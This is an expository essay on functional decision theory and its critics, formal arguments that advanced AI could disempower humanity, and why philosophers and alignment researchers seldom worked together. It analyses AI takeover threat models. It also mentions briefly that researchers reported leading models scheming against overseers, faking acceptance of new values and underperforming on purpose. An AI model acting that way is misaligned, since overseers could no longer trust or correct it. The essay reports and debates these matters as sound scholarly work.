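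A functional decision theorist notices that the predictor must have had a model of her. She and the model are like two calculators adding the same numbers, so if her reasoning leads to "one box", the model's almost certainly did too. Like the evidential theorist, she calculates an expected $990,000 from taking one box and $11,000 from taking both, so she takes one.

Evidential and functional decision theory disagree about correlations that do not come from a prediction. In the "smoking lesion" problem, smoking is harmless, but a lesion causes both cancer and a love of smoking. An evidential theorist refuses to smoke because smoking would be evidence of having the lesion. A functional theorist smokes because the lesion does not model anyone's reasoning.

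FDT differs from both rival theories on one kind of blackmail. A blackmailer has started a program that will leak a secret, costing the victim $1,000,000, unless the victim sends her $1,000. She does this only to people she predicts will pay.

| Theory | What the agent asks | Newcomb's problem | Smoking lesion | Blackmail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidential | Which act would be the best news? | One box | Refrain | Pay |
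| Causal | Which act would have the best effects? | Both boxes | Smoke | Pay |
| Functional | Which output of my decision procedure would be best? | One box | Smoke | Refuse |

A follower of functional decision theory (FDT) refuses to pay because people who refuse seldom receive such a blackmail letter. This depends on how rarely the blackmailer makes mistakes. If she mistakenly targets a refuser with probability 0.0009, refusing costs $900 on average, while paying costs $1,000 every time. If that probability were above 0.001, FDT would recommend paying.

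Yudkowsky and Soares also gave each theory a formula. Let V be the value of the outcome, x what the agent has observed, and a the option under consideration. Each theory recommends the a that maximises an expected value:

- evidential: E[V | x, act = a]
- causal: E[V | x, do(act = a)]
- functional: E[V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a)]

The "do" operation sets one quantity by hand and then updates only the things that depend on it. Causal decision theory applies it to the physical act, while functional decision theory (FDT) applies it to the output of the decision procedure, given the agent's probabilities P and a diagram G of what depends on what. FDT's diagram must show not just causes, as in causal decision theory, but also which facts depend on the result of a mathematical calculation, and nobody had a method for drawing it. Yudkowsky and Soares called this perhaps the largest open problem for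 their theory.

They also claimed to know of no "fair" problem in which FDT systematically does worse than a rival. Informally, a problem is fair if the outcome depends only on how the agent behaves in it, not on which theory led to the behaviour, but they had no formal definition of fairness. FDT therefore had an exact choice rule, but one of its inputs and the standard for judging it better than its rivals were still not fully defined.

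### Two papers and a rejection

Soares presented the theory in another paper, written with the philosopher Ben Levinstein. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Soares and Levinstein, 2017) was presented at the Formal Epistemology Workshop, an academic meeting in Seattle. In November 2019, MIRI reported that the *Journal of Philosophy*, one of the discipline's leading journals, had accepted a revised version, which appeared under the same title in May 2020 (Levinstein and Soares, 2020). The abstract that MIRI circulated in 2017 said that both standard theories face "fatal counterexamples", but the abstract on the journal's site says only "counterexamples".

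The paper by Yudkowsky and Soares did less well. Schwarz, a decision theorist who refereed it for a philosophy journal, explained why in his blog post *On Functional Decision Theory*. He wrote that he had recommended major revisions, but the editors rejected the paper because it had already been through one round and still had serious problems. He denied that the authors' outsider status played any part, and pointed out that highly ranked philosophy journals accept fewer than 5% of submissions. He thought the paper made a significant point but was not clear enough, misdescribed its place in the literature, and lacked coherent arguments for its main claims.

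Schwarz carefully distinguished these faults from his belief that the theory is wrong. He is rarely convinced by the papers he reads in journals, so disagreeing with a paper was no reason for him to reject it.

### What the critics wanted defined

Several of Schwarz's complaints concerned definitions. FDT requires an agent to suppose that a mathematical function gives a result it does not give, and Yudkowsky and Soares did not explain how to assign probabilities under such a supposition. Mathematicians make impossible suppositions to derive contradictions, and a contradiction implies everything. If the agent reasons the same way, supposing that FDT recommends two boxes implies both that the opaque box is empty and that it contains a million dollars. An agent that avoids this by not drawing some of the consequences no longer has ordinary probabilities. Yudkowsky and Soares had claimed that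 a theorem by the philosopher James Joyce, which derives expected utility from simpler conditions on preference, also covers FDT. Schwarz doubted this because the theorem requires coherent probabilities.

He also found that the paper switched between the question of what would happen if the agent did something and the question of what would happen if FDT recommended it. These have different answers in the blackmail case. If the blackmailer is never wrong, someone disposed to refuse never gets a letter, so the advantage of that disposition comes entirely from a situation in which there is nothing to refuse. Schwarz suggested dropping the first question. He also wondered why the agent should not simply suppose "I am the kind of agent who chooses A", which is an ordinary possibility and doesn't require supposing that a mathematical truth is false.

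The best-known criticism of functional decision theory (FDT) came from William MacAskill, a moral philosopher at Oxford and a founder of effective altruism. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), he said that he was not much of a decision theorist and that his note was sloppier than a philosophy paper. He published it on LessWrong after someone suggested this would be a quick way to try to understand why the rationalist community took FDT seriously and academic decision theorists did not.

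MacAskill argued that FDT was a "promissory note" and not a theory without an account of when one thing depends on another in the required sense. If the predictor knows only that Scots tend to take one box and the English both, she can do better than chance without modelling anyone's reasoning. On the natural reading, FDT treats this as a mere correlation and recommends taking both boxes, although the appeal of taking one box was a main reason for proposing the theory.

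MacAskill also doubted that there is any fact about whether two physical systems are running the same algorithm. A foreign calculator might show a minus sign wherever ours shows none, and none wherever ours shows one. The two calculators compute the same thing if foreigners use the sign to mark positive numbers, and different things if they use it as we do. MacAskill thought only the interpretation of the sign could settle which is the case. If so, whether the predictor ran the player's algorithm also depends only on interpretation.

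Abram Demski, who worked on decision theory at MIRI, replied at length under MacAskill's post. He agreed that the missing account was a serious problem, but argued that causal decision theory also takes its diagram as given. A robot playing a game against an exact copy of itself might find it easier to learn that it controls the copy's moves than that the two run on separate computers.

Demski explained that FDT was vague partly by design, because it was meant as an umbrella term for several related theories. He considered UDT a more concrete illustration. In a game with one player and a known tree of possible events, following UDT means choosing the policy with the highest expected value at the start, which doesn't require supposing anything impossible. He conceded that the FDT paper "dropped the ball" by not including a simple setting like this, in which the claim that FDT does best was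 well defined. The academic rewrite was vaguer than the forum version on this point because Yudkowsky and Soares wanted to cover harder cases.

### What definitions would not have settled

Better definitions would not answer the critics' other objections. Schwarz considered a person who can avoid ruin by paying a blackmailer $1, once, with no effect on future blackmailers. FDT may imply that she should not pay, because people who don't pay are seldom blackmailed. Schwarz called this recommendation insane, since she is already being blackmailed and cannot change that. He admitted that neither side could prove its judgement from neutral premises.

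He also gave a case in which FDT agents seem to do worse. A man knows that having a child would make him miserable, but he has reason to think his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended not having children, he would probably not exist, and he would rather exist in misery than not at all. FDT therefore recommends having the child, and he ends up worse off than a causal decision theorist who chooses not to.

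MacAskill's main example has become known as Bomb. An agent must take one of two open boxes. The left one contains a bomb that will burn her to death, and taking the right one, which is empty, costs $100. A long-dead predictor put the bomb there because she predicted that the agent would take the right box. If she had predicted the left box, she would not have put a bomb in it. Her predictions were wrong only once in a trillion trillion times. Under FDT, the agent should take the left box, even though she can see the bomb and, as the last person in the universe, has no reputation to protect.

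MacAskill thought this violated a basic condition on any decision theory. The condition, which he called Guaranteed Payoffs, is that someone who is certain what each option will lead to should choose the best one. He granted that a lot of work might solve the problems about dependence and algorithms, but he thought any form of FDT would break this condition, so a complete definition would not have won him over.

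MacAskill begins the problem after the agent has seen the bomb. Demski replied that we should judge the agent by the odds before that point, as we judge a gambler by the odds before the result is known. Agents who take the left box almost always find it empty and keep their $100. The chance of finding a bomb there is 10⁻²⁴, so taking the left box is the better policy unless burning to death is worse than losing 10²⁶ dollars.

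A MIRI employee made a similar point with a coin toss. A good predictor pays you $2 if you call the toss correctly, but only if she predicts that you would pay her $1 if you lost. Under Guaranteed Payoffs, you should keep your dollar once you have lost. People who follow this principle therefore never win anything, while people who pay when they lose gain $0.50 per toss on average.

One commenter sympathetic to UDT doubted that it handled Bomb correctly. The commenter supposed that the predictor's simulation of the agent also sees a bomb, so the agent cannot tell whether she is the simulation. If she cares only about herself, she may reason that her choice matters only if she is real, and take the right box. UDT cannot express that kind of selfishness, because it treats all copies of an agent alike. The commenter thought this was a problem for a theory of human choice but perhaps not for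 a theory for building an AI.

Both critics also suggested ways to keep the attractive parts of FDT. Schwarz proposed designing a causal decision theorist so proud that she would ruin a blackmailer even if doing so hurt her, since blackmailers would leave such an agent alone. MacAskill proposed applying causal decision theory to characters as well as acts. It can be best to be someone who cooperates, even if a particular act of cooperation is a mistake. FDT's defenders may therefore be asking which agent to build, while its critics are asking what to do now.

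### Readers without converts

Later academic work did cite the theory. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (Topper 2020), from the University of Central Florida, tests it against its rivals in a simulation of evolution. A dissertation on a related puzzle, Dicing with Death, cites the 2017 versions of both papers among the few works that discuss the case. A later paper by a causal decision theorist cites Yudkowsky and Soares alongside the journal article. Its author disagrees with their judgements about the counterexamples but accepts them for the sake of argument before examining FDT. Decision theorists were willing to cite an unpublished paper by outsiders, although they may have found it through Levinstein and the workshop.

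The disagreement was still going in June 2026, when the blog post *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* claimed that virtually all analytic philosophers who sympathise with the rationalist movement think it makes philosophical errors, especially about decision theory. This is one critic's impression, not a survey. LessWrong readers gave the post a negative score.

The two sides have also not always replied to each other directly, so although the theory reached academics, part of its defence stayed on LessWrong. The person who shared Schwarz's post there, in *On Functional Decision Theory (Wolfgang Schwarz)*, declined to comment on Schwarz's blog because of "his confusion about the theory". Another LessWrong user wrote a long rebuttal that forum readers admired, but Schwarz saw it only after a visitor to his blog mentioned it more than a year later. He answered that he understood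 the point but still found no argument for it.

### Chalmers asks for premises

In 2010, Chalmers set out his own argument about the intelligence explosion in numbered premises. In 2023, he asked on Twitter whether there was a canonical source for the argument that advanced AI will end in ruin, and he wanted one with premises and a conclusion. Yudkowsky referred him to lists of considerations, but Chalmers still couldn't see how they formed an argument.

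Rob Bensinger of MIRI replied that the real reason people expected ruin was not a crisp deduction. They had gradually raised their probabilities because of many separate pieces of evidence, and the ones that mattered most differed from person to person. He then wrote a structured version anyway. It concerns "STEM-level AGI", meaning AI that can reason about all the hard sciences about as well as humans can. In simplified form, it runs:

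1. Such systems will want to kill all humans if they can, provided they understand their situation and do not value human survival for its own sake.
2. They will not value human survival for its own sake.
3. Early systems will become capable enough to understand their situation and to kill everyone.
4. If 1 to 3 hold and no breakthrough in alignment or global coordination is likely to come in time, early systems will very probably kill everyone.
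5. No such breakthrough is likely to come in time.

Bensinger concluded that early STEM-level AGI will very probably kill everyone. He qualified each of his first three premises with "as a strong default" and assumed in all three that no breakthrough had occurred.

If each of the three defaults had a probability of 90% given the ones before it, the probability of all three holding would be only about 73%. Bensinger saw that someone could accept every default and still deny that they were strong enough together. He suggested that he could reply by defining "strong default" as one strong enough to make premise 4 true. That would protect premise 4 but make the first three premises harder to accept.

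He also adapted the argument to readers outside his own circle. He wrote more than usual about the "goals" of AI systems, and he wrote about "human survival", although he thought the more important claim was that AI would create nothing of value in our place. Anyone can see why being killed is bad, but a claim about the value of the distant future might have led readers into another debate.

Another forum user thought Yudkowsky and Chalmers had partly talked past each other, and wrote a version for analytic philosophers in 16 numbered steps. It describes an AI's goals as a utility function. It claims that most possible utility functions are hostile to human values, so an unreliable method of choosing one will probably produce a hostile one. It also claims that developers will use gradient descent, the standard way of adjusting a neural network, and that this method is unreliable. To support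 these claims, it argues that resources are limited, so almost any two goals compete for them, and it draws the same analogy with natural selection that Soares had used for the sharp left turn.

The author warned that some of the steps were not deductively valid, but the weak points are now easy to find. Agents whose goals compete for resources need not be hostile, since people with different goals often trade. Training does not pick a utility function at random, so the properties of most possible utility functions matter little. Pope's objection to the analogy with natural selection applies to step 15.

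### Carlsmith's probabilities

A more detailed version already existed. Joe Carlsmith, who had trained as a philosopher and worked for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, published the report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* in 2021. He gave each premise a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones were true, with 2070 as the deadline:

| Premise | Probability |
|---|---|
| Building powerful AI systems that plan and act strategically becomes possible and affordable | 65% |
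| People have strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use | 40% |
| Some misaligned systems seek power in highly damaging ways | 65% |
| This grows until humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplying these gives about 5%. Carlsmith later raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

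His format addresses the difficulty in Bensinger's, because a reader who finds each premise fairly likely can see how quickly their combined probability falls. But someone who thinks catastrophe could come about in several independent ways may feel that a single chain of premises omits most of those ways. Bensinger's description of his own reasoning was closer to this view.

The people Open Philanthropy asked to review the report included Soares and academic philosophers, among them Levinstein, Christian Tarsney, David Thorstad and David Wallace. Their overall estimates ranged from far below 1% to more than 75%. The premises showed where the reviewers disagreed but did not lead them to agree. The philosophers' participation is only weak evidence that premises attract outsiders, because Open Philanthropy had invited them.

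### Two premises and their critics

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, three academic philosophers, reduced the argument to two premises in a paper on "AI survival stories" for the journal *Philosophy of AI*. The first is that AI systems will become extremely powerful, and the second is that if they do, they will destroy humanity. Humanity survives only if at least one premise is false, and each survival story is a way that one could be false. The first is false if a scientific barrier or a ban on the research stops AI systems from becoming that powerful. The second is false if the systems' goals keep them from destroying us, or if we can reliably detect and disable the ones that would.

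In the conclusion, AI destroys humanity if it causes extinction, drastically reduces the population, or takes away people's ability to control their own future. The argument covers the next few thousand years. A reader can therefore accept the second premise without expecting a sudden massacre.

The journal published four commentaries and a reply. The commentaries were by Rory Svarc; Aksel Sterri and Peder Skjelbred; Leonard Dung; and Kate Vredenburgh, who did not all criticize the same thing.

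| Commentary | Where it bears on the argument | Main point |
|---|---|---|
| Svarc | Premise 2 | The case against alignment does not show that powerful AI would want to destroy humanity |
| Dung | Premise 2, and the probability estimates | Aligned AI systems might restrain misaligned ones, and other survival stories may be missing |
| Sterri and Skjelbred | Premise 1 | Unrest over automation could lead to a ban |
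| Vredenburgh | The definition of destruction | It omits a future in which people survive but live badly, and risks that build up slowly are harder to handle |

Svarc's *Defending Alignment* answered several claims, including the argument by Cappelen and colleagues that AI systems will have goals that conflict with ours. Svarc replied that nation-states also have such goals, and that this alone gives us little reason to expect a powerful one to destroy humanity. A critic would need to describe how the conflict leads to destruction.

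Svarc then turned to instrumental convergence, the thesis that power is useful for almost any goal, so agents with very different goals will seek it. He pointed out that the thesis does not specify how much power they will seek. A father needs some resources to look after his children, but that does not mean he should always want more. The argument depends on a stronger claim, that for a wide range of goals the best plan is to seek power even if this destroys humanity, and Svarc found no defence of it.

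Cappelen and colleagues had also cited failures of existing training methods. Svarc replied that the examples of goal misgeneralization collected by Shah and colleagues, such as a language model asking an unnecessary question before doing a sum, were poor evidence that future systems will want to destroy humanity.

In their reply, Cappelen and colleagues clarified that each consideration was meant to make successful alignment somewhat less likely, not to prove that alignment will fail. They accepted much of what Svarc had written about nation-states but noted that states keep the peace partly by deterrence, which may not work against something vastly more powerful. They also agreed that the strength of the argument from instrumental convergence was unsettled, citing the philosopher Dmitri Gallow's finding that some traditional versions may fail in standard decision theory if we know nothing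 about an AI's goals. Gallow had gone beyond criticising the argument and produced a result about one of its steps.

They also had newer evidence about training, as researchers had since reported that leading AI models schemed against their overseers in tests, pretended to have accepted new values, and deliberately underperformed. Some of the disagreement therefore changed because of new evidence rather than better-worded premises.

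Dung's point showed that if the list of survival stories is incomplete, the method can give only an upper bound on the risk. Cappelen and colleagues agreed in principle, but compared their method to estimating whether a friend will miss a party. Someone who has considered illness, a cancelled babysitter and a better party has probably covered most of the reasons. This comparison assumes that we understand what could save us from AI about as well as we understand why people miss parties.

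They were more sceptical about a ban. They knew of no case in which fear of unrest had permanently stopped automation in an industry, though New Jersey still doesn't let drivers pump their own petrol. Unrest in one country would also leave other countries free to continue.

Even this exchange had trouble with definitions. Svarc noted that Cappelen and colleagues claimed to raise "significant challenges" to each survival story without explaining what made a challenge significant, so he had to infer a standard from their probabilities. In response to Vredenburgh's objection, Cappelen and colleagues acknowledged that their definition of existential risk had left out lasting low welfare. The exchange was still useful because each commentator could identify the claim at issue.

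### What else changed with the wording

The two FDT papers are unusually close to a controlled comparison, because they presented the same theory at about the same time and Soares co-wrote both. One had an academic co-author, went through an academic workshop and appeared in a leading journal, while editors rejected the other. Schwarz's report suggests that clarity and knowledge of the literature mattered, and an academic co-author could have helped with both. The journal can hardly have required a full account of logical dependence, because Demski still described that as unsolved two months before MIRI announced the acceptance. Critics could attack the theory for its missing definitions, but it was still publishable.

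The journals may also have accepted one paper and rejected the other because they used different referees. Schwarz thought even the rejected paper could probably have been published after more revision.

For the argument about catastrophe, public attention changed at least as much as the wording. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and the more capable GPT-4 in March 2023, and Chalmers asked his question that spring. His interest came before Bensinger's premises, so they cannot have caused it. Carlsmith's premises had been public for two years by then, and the main philosophical responses to them came from people Open Philanthropy had asked to review them.

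By the time Cappelen and colleagues wrote, there was also a specialist journal to publish the argument and its critics. Simon Goldstein, one of Cappelen's co-authors, had already worked on the shutdown problem and had ties to the Center for AI Safety. Svarc worked at Arb Research, a consultancy, rather than a university. Although the exchange took place in an academic journal, not all of its participants were new to the subject, and some would probably have argued about AI risk without a numbered version of the argument.

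## What philosophers and alignment researchers say kept them apart

In August 2019, ten years after he proposed updateless decision theory, Wei Dai asked William MacAskill why so few philosophers worked on alignment. MacAskill was taking questions from readers of the Effective Altruism Forum. Dai could think of only two people in the field with a philosophical background: a doctoral student who worked on alignment directly, and Nick Bostrom, who occasionally published something relevant.

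Several philosophers answered this question or a similar one that Dai asked in 2025, and computer scientists have given their own accounts. These answers show what reasons people give, and sometimes why a particular person made a particular choice. Almost everyone who answered already knew the field, so we learn much less about philosophers who never looked at alignment and had no reason to explain their absence on a forum.

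### A small profession with other projects

MacAskill (2019), in *Ask Me Anything!*, replied that he didn't have a great answer. He thought there were not many philosophers in the world, and that most were busy with their own research. Those who sympathised with effective altruism tended to feel that their skills suited global priorities research, the academic study of how to do the most good with limited resources.

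He also guessed that philosophers were not convinced of the value of "agent foundations", the mathematical study of idealised agents associated with MIRI, and that they felt they would need a year to learn machine learning before they could contribute to technical safety research. He based this guess on "maybe one or two very brief impressions".

If the guess is right, the two obstacles reinforced each other. Agent foundations needed the least machine learning, so a philosopher who rejected it was left with work that required a year of retraining. It also already had some of the most exact definitions in the field. More definitions would not have helped much, because these philosophers objected to the approach. MacAskill published his own criticism of functional decision theory the same year, so he may have been describing himself as well as his colleagues.

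Some philosophers may also have understood the case for working on AI risk and found it weak. Elsewhere in the thread, MacAskill wrote that he had lowered his estimate of the total existential risk this century from about 20% to less than 1%, partly because he now gave less weight to the arguments of Yudkowsky and Bostrom, which predated deep learning and which he found hard to fit to actual progress in the field. He still thought work on AI was extremely important, but a philosopher without his other commitments could have accepted the same reasoning and gone back to her own work.

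His evidence on vocabulary is indirect, since he was talking about effective altruism as a whole and not alignment in particular. Asked what he would change about the movement, he said that some people found it unwelcoming, partly because its members used a lot of jargon. Others found it arrogant because it gave more weight to arguments from inside the community. He stressed that these were outsiders' impressions and might be unfair. In another answer he complained of a double standard, in which members happily tore apart careful academic research but trusted their own side's arguments even if nobody had reviewed them rigorously.

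### Nine topics for philosophers

Later on the day he asked his question, Dai thought of another possible reason, that philosophers might not know alignment contained problems they could work on. He listed the problems that had come up in his own thinking and moved the list to the Alignment Forum as *Problems in AI Alignment that philosophers could potentially contribute to* (2019).

MacAskill pointed out that quite a few of these topics were more or less mainstream, so philosophers were already working on them. Elliott Thornley, the philosopher who restated the shutdown problem, made the same point in 2025. The last column shows whether one, both or neither of them named each topic, or part of it, as existing philosophy.

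| Topic | Some of Dai's questions | Named as existing philosophy |
|---|---|---|
| Decision theory | How should we resolve the standard debates? How should an agent reason about a mathematical fact being different, or about programs that can read each other's code? | By both, for the standard debates |
| Infinite and astronomical ethics | Should we care more about a universe that can do more computation? | By both |
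| Fair distribution | Who should receive the benefits of advanced AI, and do people at other times count? | By both |
| "Metaphilosophical paternalism" | If people decide what to do with their share using their own philosophical abilities, will that turn out well? | By one |
| Metaphilosophy | What is correct philosophical reasoning, and how could we specify it in an AI's design? | By both, except for the design |
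| Philosophical forecasting | Will AI speed up philosophy more or less than other kinds of progress? | By neither |
| Combining preferences | How should an AI combine its users' preferences, or two AIs merge theirs? | By one, for users |
| Normativity | What is it for something to be required or justified, and does an AI need to understand this? | By both |
| "Metaethical policing" | What does an alignment proposal silently assume about the nature of morality? | By neither |

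Dai agreed that much of this was familiar, but he wanted philosophers to consider it in the context of AI. Many decision theorists ask which theory best fits our intuitions about how people should choose. For alignment, he thought it more useful to ask what would happen if an AI followed each theory, and which result we would prefer. He also hoped philosophers would point alignment researchers to relevant results in the philosophical literature. MacAskill agreed that there was plenty of work to do, and particularly liked the items on metaethical policing.

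Dai's list is a rough test of the explanations based on awareness and vocabulary, though a weak one because he published it on a forum that most philosophers don't read. Much of the list uses philosophers' own terms, but few of its questions specify what would count as an answer. In 2025, Dai reported that a few philosophers had told him the list was helpful or that they would consider working on some of the problems, but he knew of no concrete follow-ups. Awareness did matter to at least one person with a philosophy PhD, who wrote to him privately in 2019 to say they hadn't realised their background might be useful and to ask how they could help.

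Alignment researchers also disagreed about what philosophers should do. Richard Ngo replied to Dai that he would rather have philosophers analyse the arguments for taking AI risk seriously, and concepts such as "agency" and "goal-directed behaviour". He thought this work needed clear thinking more than a background in machine learning. A commenter under the list described their own priorities as almost entirely different from Dai's.

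That commenter and Dai then argued over whether the term "rational agent" needed more work. Dai thought defining it by a utility function was intuitive and useful, and cited the field of economics as evidence. The commenter thought such definitions weren't very helpful and that philosophers were best placed to improve on them. So a philosopher who offered to define agency would have heard from one insider that this was a high priority and from another that economists had largely done it.

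Another commenter objected that philosophers had more or less finished with several items, including the nature of normativity, and had reached unsatisfying answers. The commenter said that asking people to keep digging there would produce "sad miners". The person who featured the list on the site liked it, but suggested explaining each item in more detail and linking to the background, since people often give up on a problem when they can't see how they could help.

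### Little demand for philosophical work

Dai raised the matter again in 2025, in a comment on an essay by Ord. In *How well does RL scale?*, Ord (2025) argued that training language models by reinforcement learning gives surprisingly poor returns, and that most of the improvement comes from letting the models think for longer. Dai thought it was a very bad sign that Ord, one of the few philosophers concerned about AI risk, was doing empirical research that many other people could do.

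Toby Ord replied that he had been debating much the same question himself. He divided his research time about evenly between AI scaling and more philosophical work on existential risk and the long-term future. He suspected the philosophical work was generally more important, but progress was easier to show in the scaling essays, and more people wanted them. His job at Oxford's AI Governance Initiative also required him to produce work that a fair number of people found useful.

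This is unusually direct evidence that career incentives mattered, because Ord was explaining his own choice. He was also well established, and a young philosopher looking for a first permanent job would presumably feel the same pressure more strongly.

Dai then asked why so few philosophers worked in alignment or closely with its researchers. He knew of only one, Amanda Askell. In *All of Toby_Ord's Comments + Replies*, Ord wrote that about 99% of academic philosophers were "doing their own thing", had not heard of these problems, and probably wouldn't change fields if they had. He added that persuading someone to change their life's work usually takes hours of conversation and is especially hard for someone outside their field.

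The other group consisted of perhaps 50 philosophers who engaged with effective altruism or AI safety. MacAskill and Joe Carlsmith had worked on several of the topics on Dai's list, and some others had left philosophy to work on alignment. Ord thought that some of the rest had not seen the list and others were not convinced its problems were the best use of their time.

His 99% is a rhetorical figure rather than a measurement, but if it is even roughly right, a better definition in a forum post could have affected only a small minority. For everyone else, venue or awareness would have been the first obstacle, and he didn't think awareness alone would be enough.

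Ord also blamed the lack of incentives and of any credible sign that the work was wanted. He thought people in the field had little desire for it and probably wouldn't use it when deploying AI systems unless its author also worked hard to meet the right people and persuade them to take it seriously. Dai found this alarming and compared AI companies to people trying to build a particle collider with engineers but no physicists. Thornley replied that Anthropic had at least a few philosophers working on alignment.

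The 2019 thread includes an earlier sign of the same problem. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours had published advice for philosophers that suggested journalism or technology policy for those leaving academia, which Dai considered a waste of their training. Its main author, Arden Koehler, added more places where a philosopher could work on AI, but hesitated to recommend individual grants because she thought independent research would rarely be the right choice for someone who could not get a post. Dai answered that a typical safety organisation might be unwilling to hire someone with mainly a philosophy background, so that person might have to take the risk of doing independent research to prove their worth before getting a salaried job.

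### Why Thornley chose a smaller problem

Thornley is the best-documented case of a philosopher considering Dai's problems and deciding not to work on them. According to an earlier forum profile, he had mostly written about the moral importance of future generations and had been a philosophy fellow at the Center for AI Safety, but expected to work mainly on AI from then on. When he made that change, he seriously considered the kinds of questions on the list.

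Thornley agreed that many of the questions were important, but he doubted he would get anywhere with them. Each one, he argued, requires a philosopher to read and think hard about at least ten papers, and probably many more. An attempt to settle it has to deal with everything people have already said, so it will be at least as long as a book, and it is hard to get anyone to read a book. Even then, the philosopher probably won't be confident in her answer. If she is, other philosophers will raise a point she missed or have different basic intuitions, and neither side can argue the other out of theirs.

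His example was Derek Parfit, who spent decades on *On What Matters*, in which he tried to settle the central questions of ethics. Parfit tried hard to persuade other philosophers, but very few agreed with him. Thornley attributed much of this to basic intuitions. The philosopher Bernard Williams, for instance, lacked the concept of a reason that Parfit's theory depended on, and no argument could give it to him.

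Thornley added that AI researchers had little interest in such work, since otherwise they would already be discussing Parfit's book and others like it. For these reasons, he chose to use decision theory to design safer agents. His October 2023 forum post on the shutdown problem was subtitled "An AI Engineering Puzzle for Decision Theorists".

His account better supports the explanation that the questions were too hard in any wording than the explanation that they lacked definitions. One of his examples was population ethics, which compares outcomes with different numbers of people in them. Its conditions are stated exactly, and philosophers have proved that every possible theory has some unpleasant implication. Despite this exactness, they still disagree about which implication to accept.

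The shutdown theorems also force a choice between plausible conditions, but an engineer can give one up and see whether the resulting agent is safe and useful, while a moral philosopher who gives up a principle still has to persuade colleagues that it was false. Thornley may have been drawn to the shutdown problem more by the prospect of solving it than by its definitions.

In another comment, he guessed offhand that perhaps 10% of papers in analytic philosophy contain some kind of proof. If that is close, most analytic philosophers are used to publishing arguments in prose, and the informality of alignment problems would not have been strange to them.

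Dai saw the difficulty of the questions as a reason to slow down AI development, to give people time to answer them. Thornley was more optimistic about waiting. He expected an aligned AI would probably be a corrigible assistant with no philosophical views of its own that it wanted to act on. Such assistants could set out all the views on a question, the serious objections to each, the replies to those objections, and so on. Human philosophers spend whole lifetimes working out a small part of this, and later philosophers can't be sure that the earlier work is right.

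Dai answered that the number of arguments grows exponentially with each round of replies, and that philosophers who have read the same literature still reach different conclusions. People might have more AI-written philosophy than they could read, and be tempted to let the AI decide. The dispute affects who joins the field, because a philosopher who agrees with Thornley has a reason to postpone the largest questions, even when they are well stated.

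### Making problems legible before solving them

Dai changed what he was asking for after this discussion. In November 2025 he published *Legible vs Illegible AI Safety Problems*, which calls a problem legible if company leaders and policymakers can understand it. They are unlikely to deploy an AI, or let others deploy one, while they can see that a legible problem is unsolved, but they may go ahead without noticing an illegible one.

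He concluded from this that solving a highly legible problem may do little good or even some harm, because it removes the obstacle holding leaders back and leaves less time for the problems they cannot see. He also concluded that making an illegible problem legible is almost as good as solving it, because leaders will then wait for a solution.

Dai told Thornley that he no longer necessarily wanted philosophers to attack the hard problems directly, and that they could start by explaining the problems to AI researchers, decision-makers and the public. Ord called this "a very nice and clear idea" and thought it robustly valuable. Thornley agreed that it would help, mainly by making people more likely to use future AI systems to solve the problems. He doubted that people would slow down or try very hard to solve them first.

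The proposal avoids several of Thornley's objections, because a philosopher can explain why a question matters without settling it or converting her colleagues. Making a problem legible differs from stating it precisely. A minister can understand "nobody knows how this system will interpret fairness" without a definition of fairness, but an exact conjecture about circuits may mean nothing to her. Dai was therefore asking for clearer explanations for a new audience, and definitions would help only if that audience could use them.

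Even this may be too much to hope for. Days later, in *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize*, Dai listed many such problems and expressed some hopelessness about making all of them legible to the right people, even with the greatest plausible effort. Dai had been writing about some of them for many years.

### Why alignment researchers did not write papers

The philosophers explained why they had not come to the forums, but David Krueger, the AI professor, asked why people on the forums did not go to the academics. In a 2023 LessWrong post, he described urging alignment researchers outside universities to publish at machine learning conferences. Transformer lists the three reasons they gave for not doing so: everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them, they didn't know how to write machine learning papers, and they were too busy and nobody wanted to.

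Krueger described his account as "brief, stylized" and based it on a few conversations, so the three reasons are not survey findings. They are still informative, because none of them is that the work was too imprecise to publish. The first amounts to a lack of interest in outsiders, and Krueger replied that people the researchers didn't know might have valuable expertise. He also replied that the researchers could learn to write papers or hire someone to help. When they said they lacked the time and motivation, he concluded that their funding should depend on producing work that others could read.

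Krueger then offered what he called a cynical thought, that not publishing protects a researcher from competition. Anyone who wants to enter the area has to talk to her, and she needn't worry that someone more skilled will pick her work apart or overtake her. Krueger said he was only pointing out the incentives, not accusing anyone of bad motives.

Several people rejected this. One replied that anyone can follow a link and read a forum post without talking to its author, whereas journals often charge for access and use a more cryptic style. Another pointed out that an author who publishes only on LessWrong will get fewer citations and less recognition, and risks having her ideas stolen. This commenter proposed a simpler explanation, that perhaps papers weren't worth the trouble, or perhaps people exaggerated the trouble because writing papers is boring.

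Steven Byrnes, the alignment researcher who had tried to reconcile the two sides on the sharp left turn, defended the decision not to publish. He thought that for some projects, getting the results into a machine learning conference would at least halve the amount of alignment research done. He compared alignment researchers with climate modellers, who he thought should spend most of their time improving their models with other modellers, in their own jargon, and leave most of the public explanation to people who like doing it. On this view, a specialised vocabulary is useful even though it keeps some people out.

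Byrnes, who wrote about neuroscience as well as alignment, also cited his own experience. In two years of full-time alignment work, he had published no peer-reviewed papers on it. He was confident that far more neuroscientists knew his ideas than if he had spent that time on journal articles. Sometimes he read a paper closely and contacted its author, who told him he might be the first person to have read it closely apart from collaborators and referees.

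A critic replied that Byrnes was unusually proactive and had a PhD, and that academics would be less likely to take an unknown young researcher with no publication record seriously. The critic, who had written for both journals and forums, found that writing for peer review forced him to think more clearly. He suspected that some forum research felt like progress only because nobody had checked it. He thought academic reviewers would quickly reject it because it unknowingly repeated earlier work or wasn't thought through.

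Commenters disagreed about how much effort a preprint takes. One said a post that already looked like a paper could be ready in less than an hour. Another understood that moderators of the main preprint server rejected posts unless their authors worked seriously to make them resemble academic papers.

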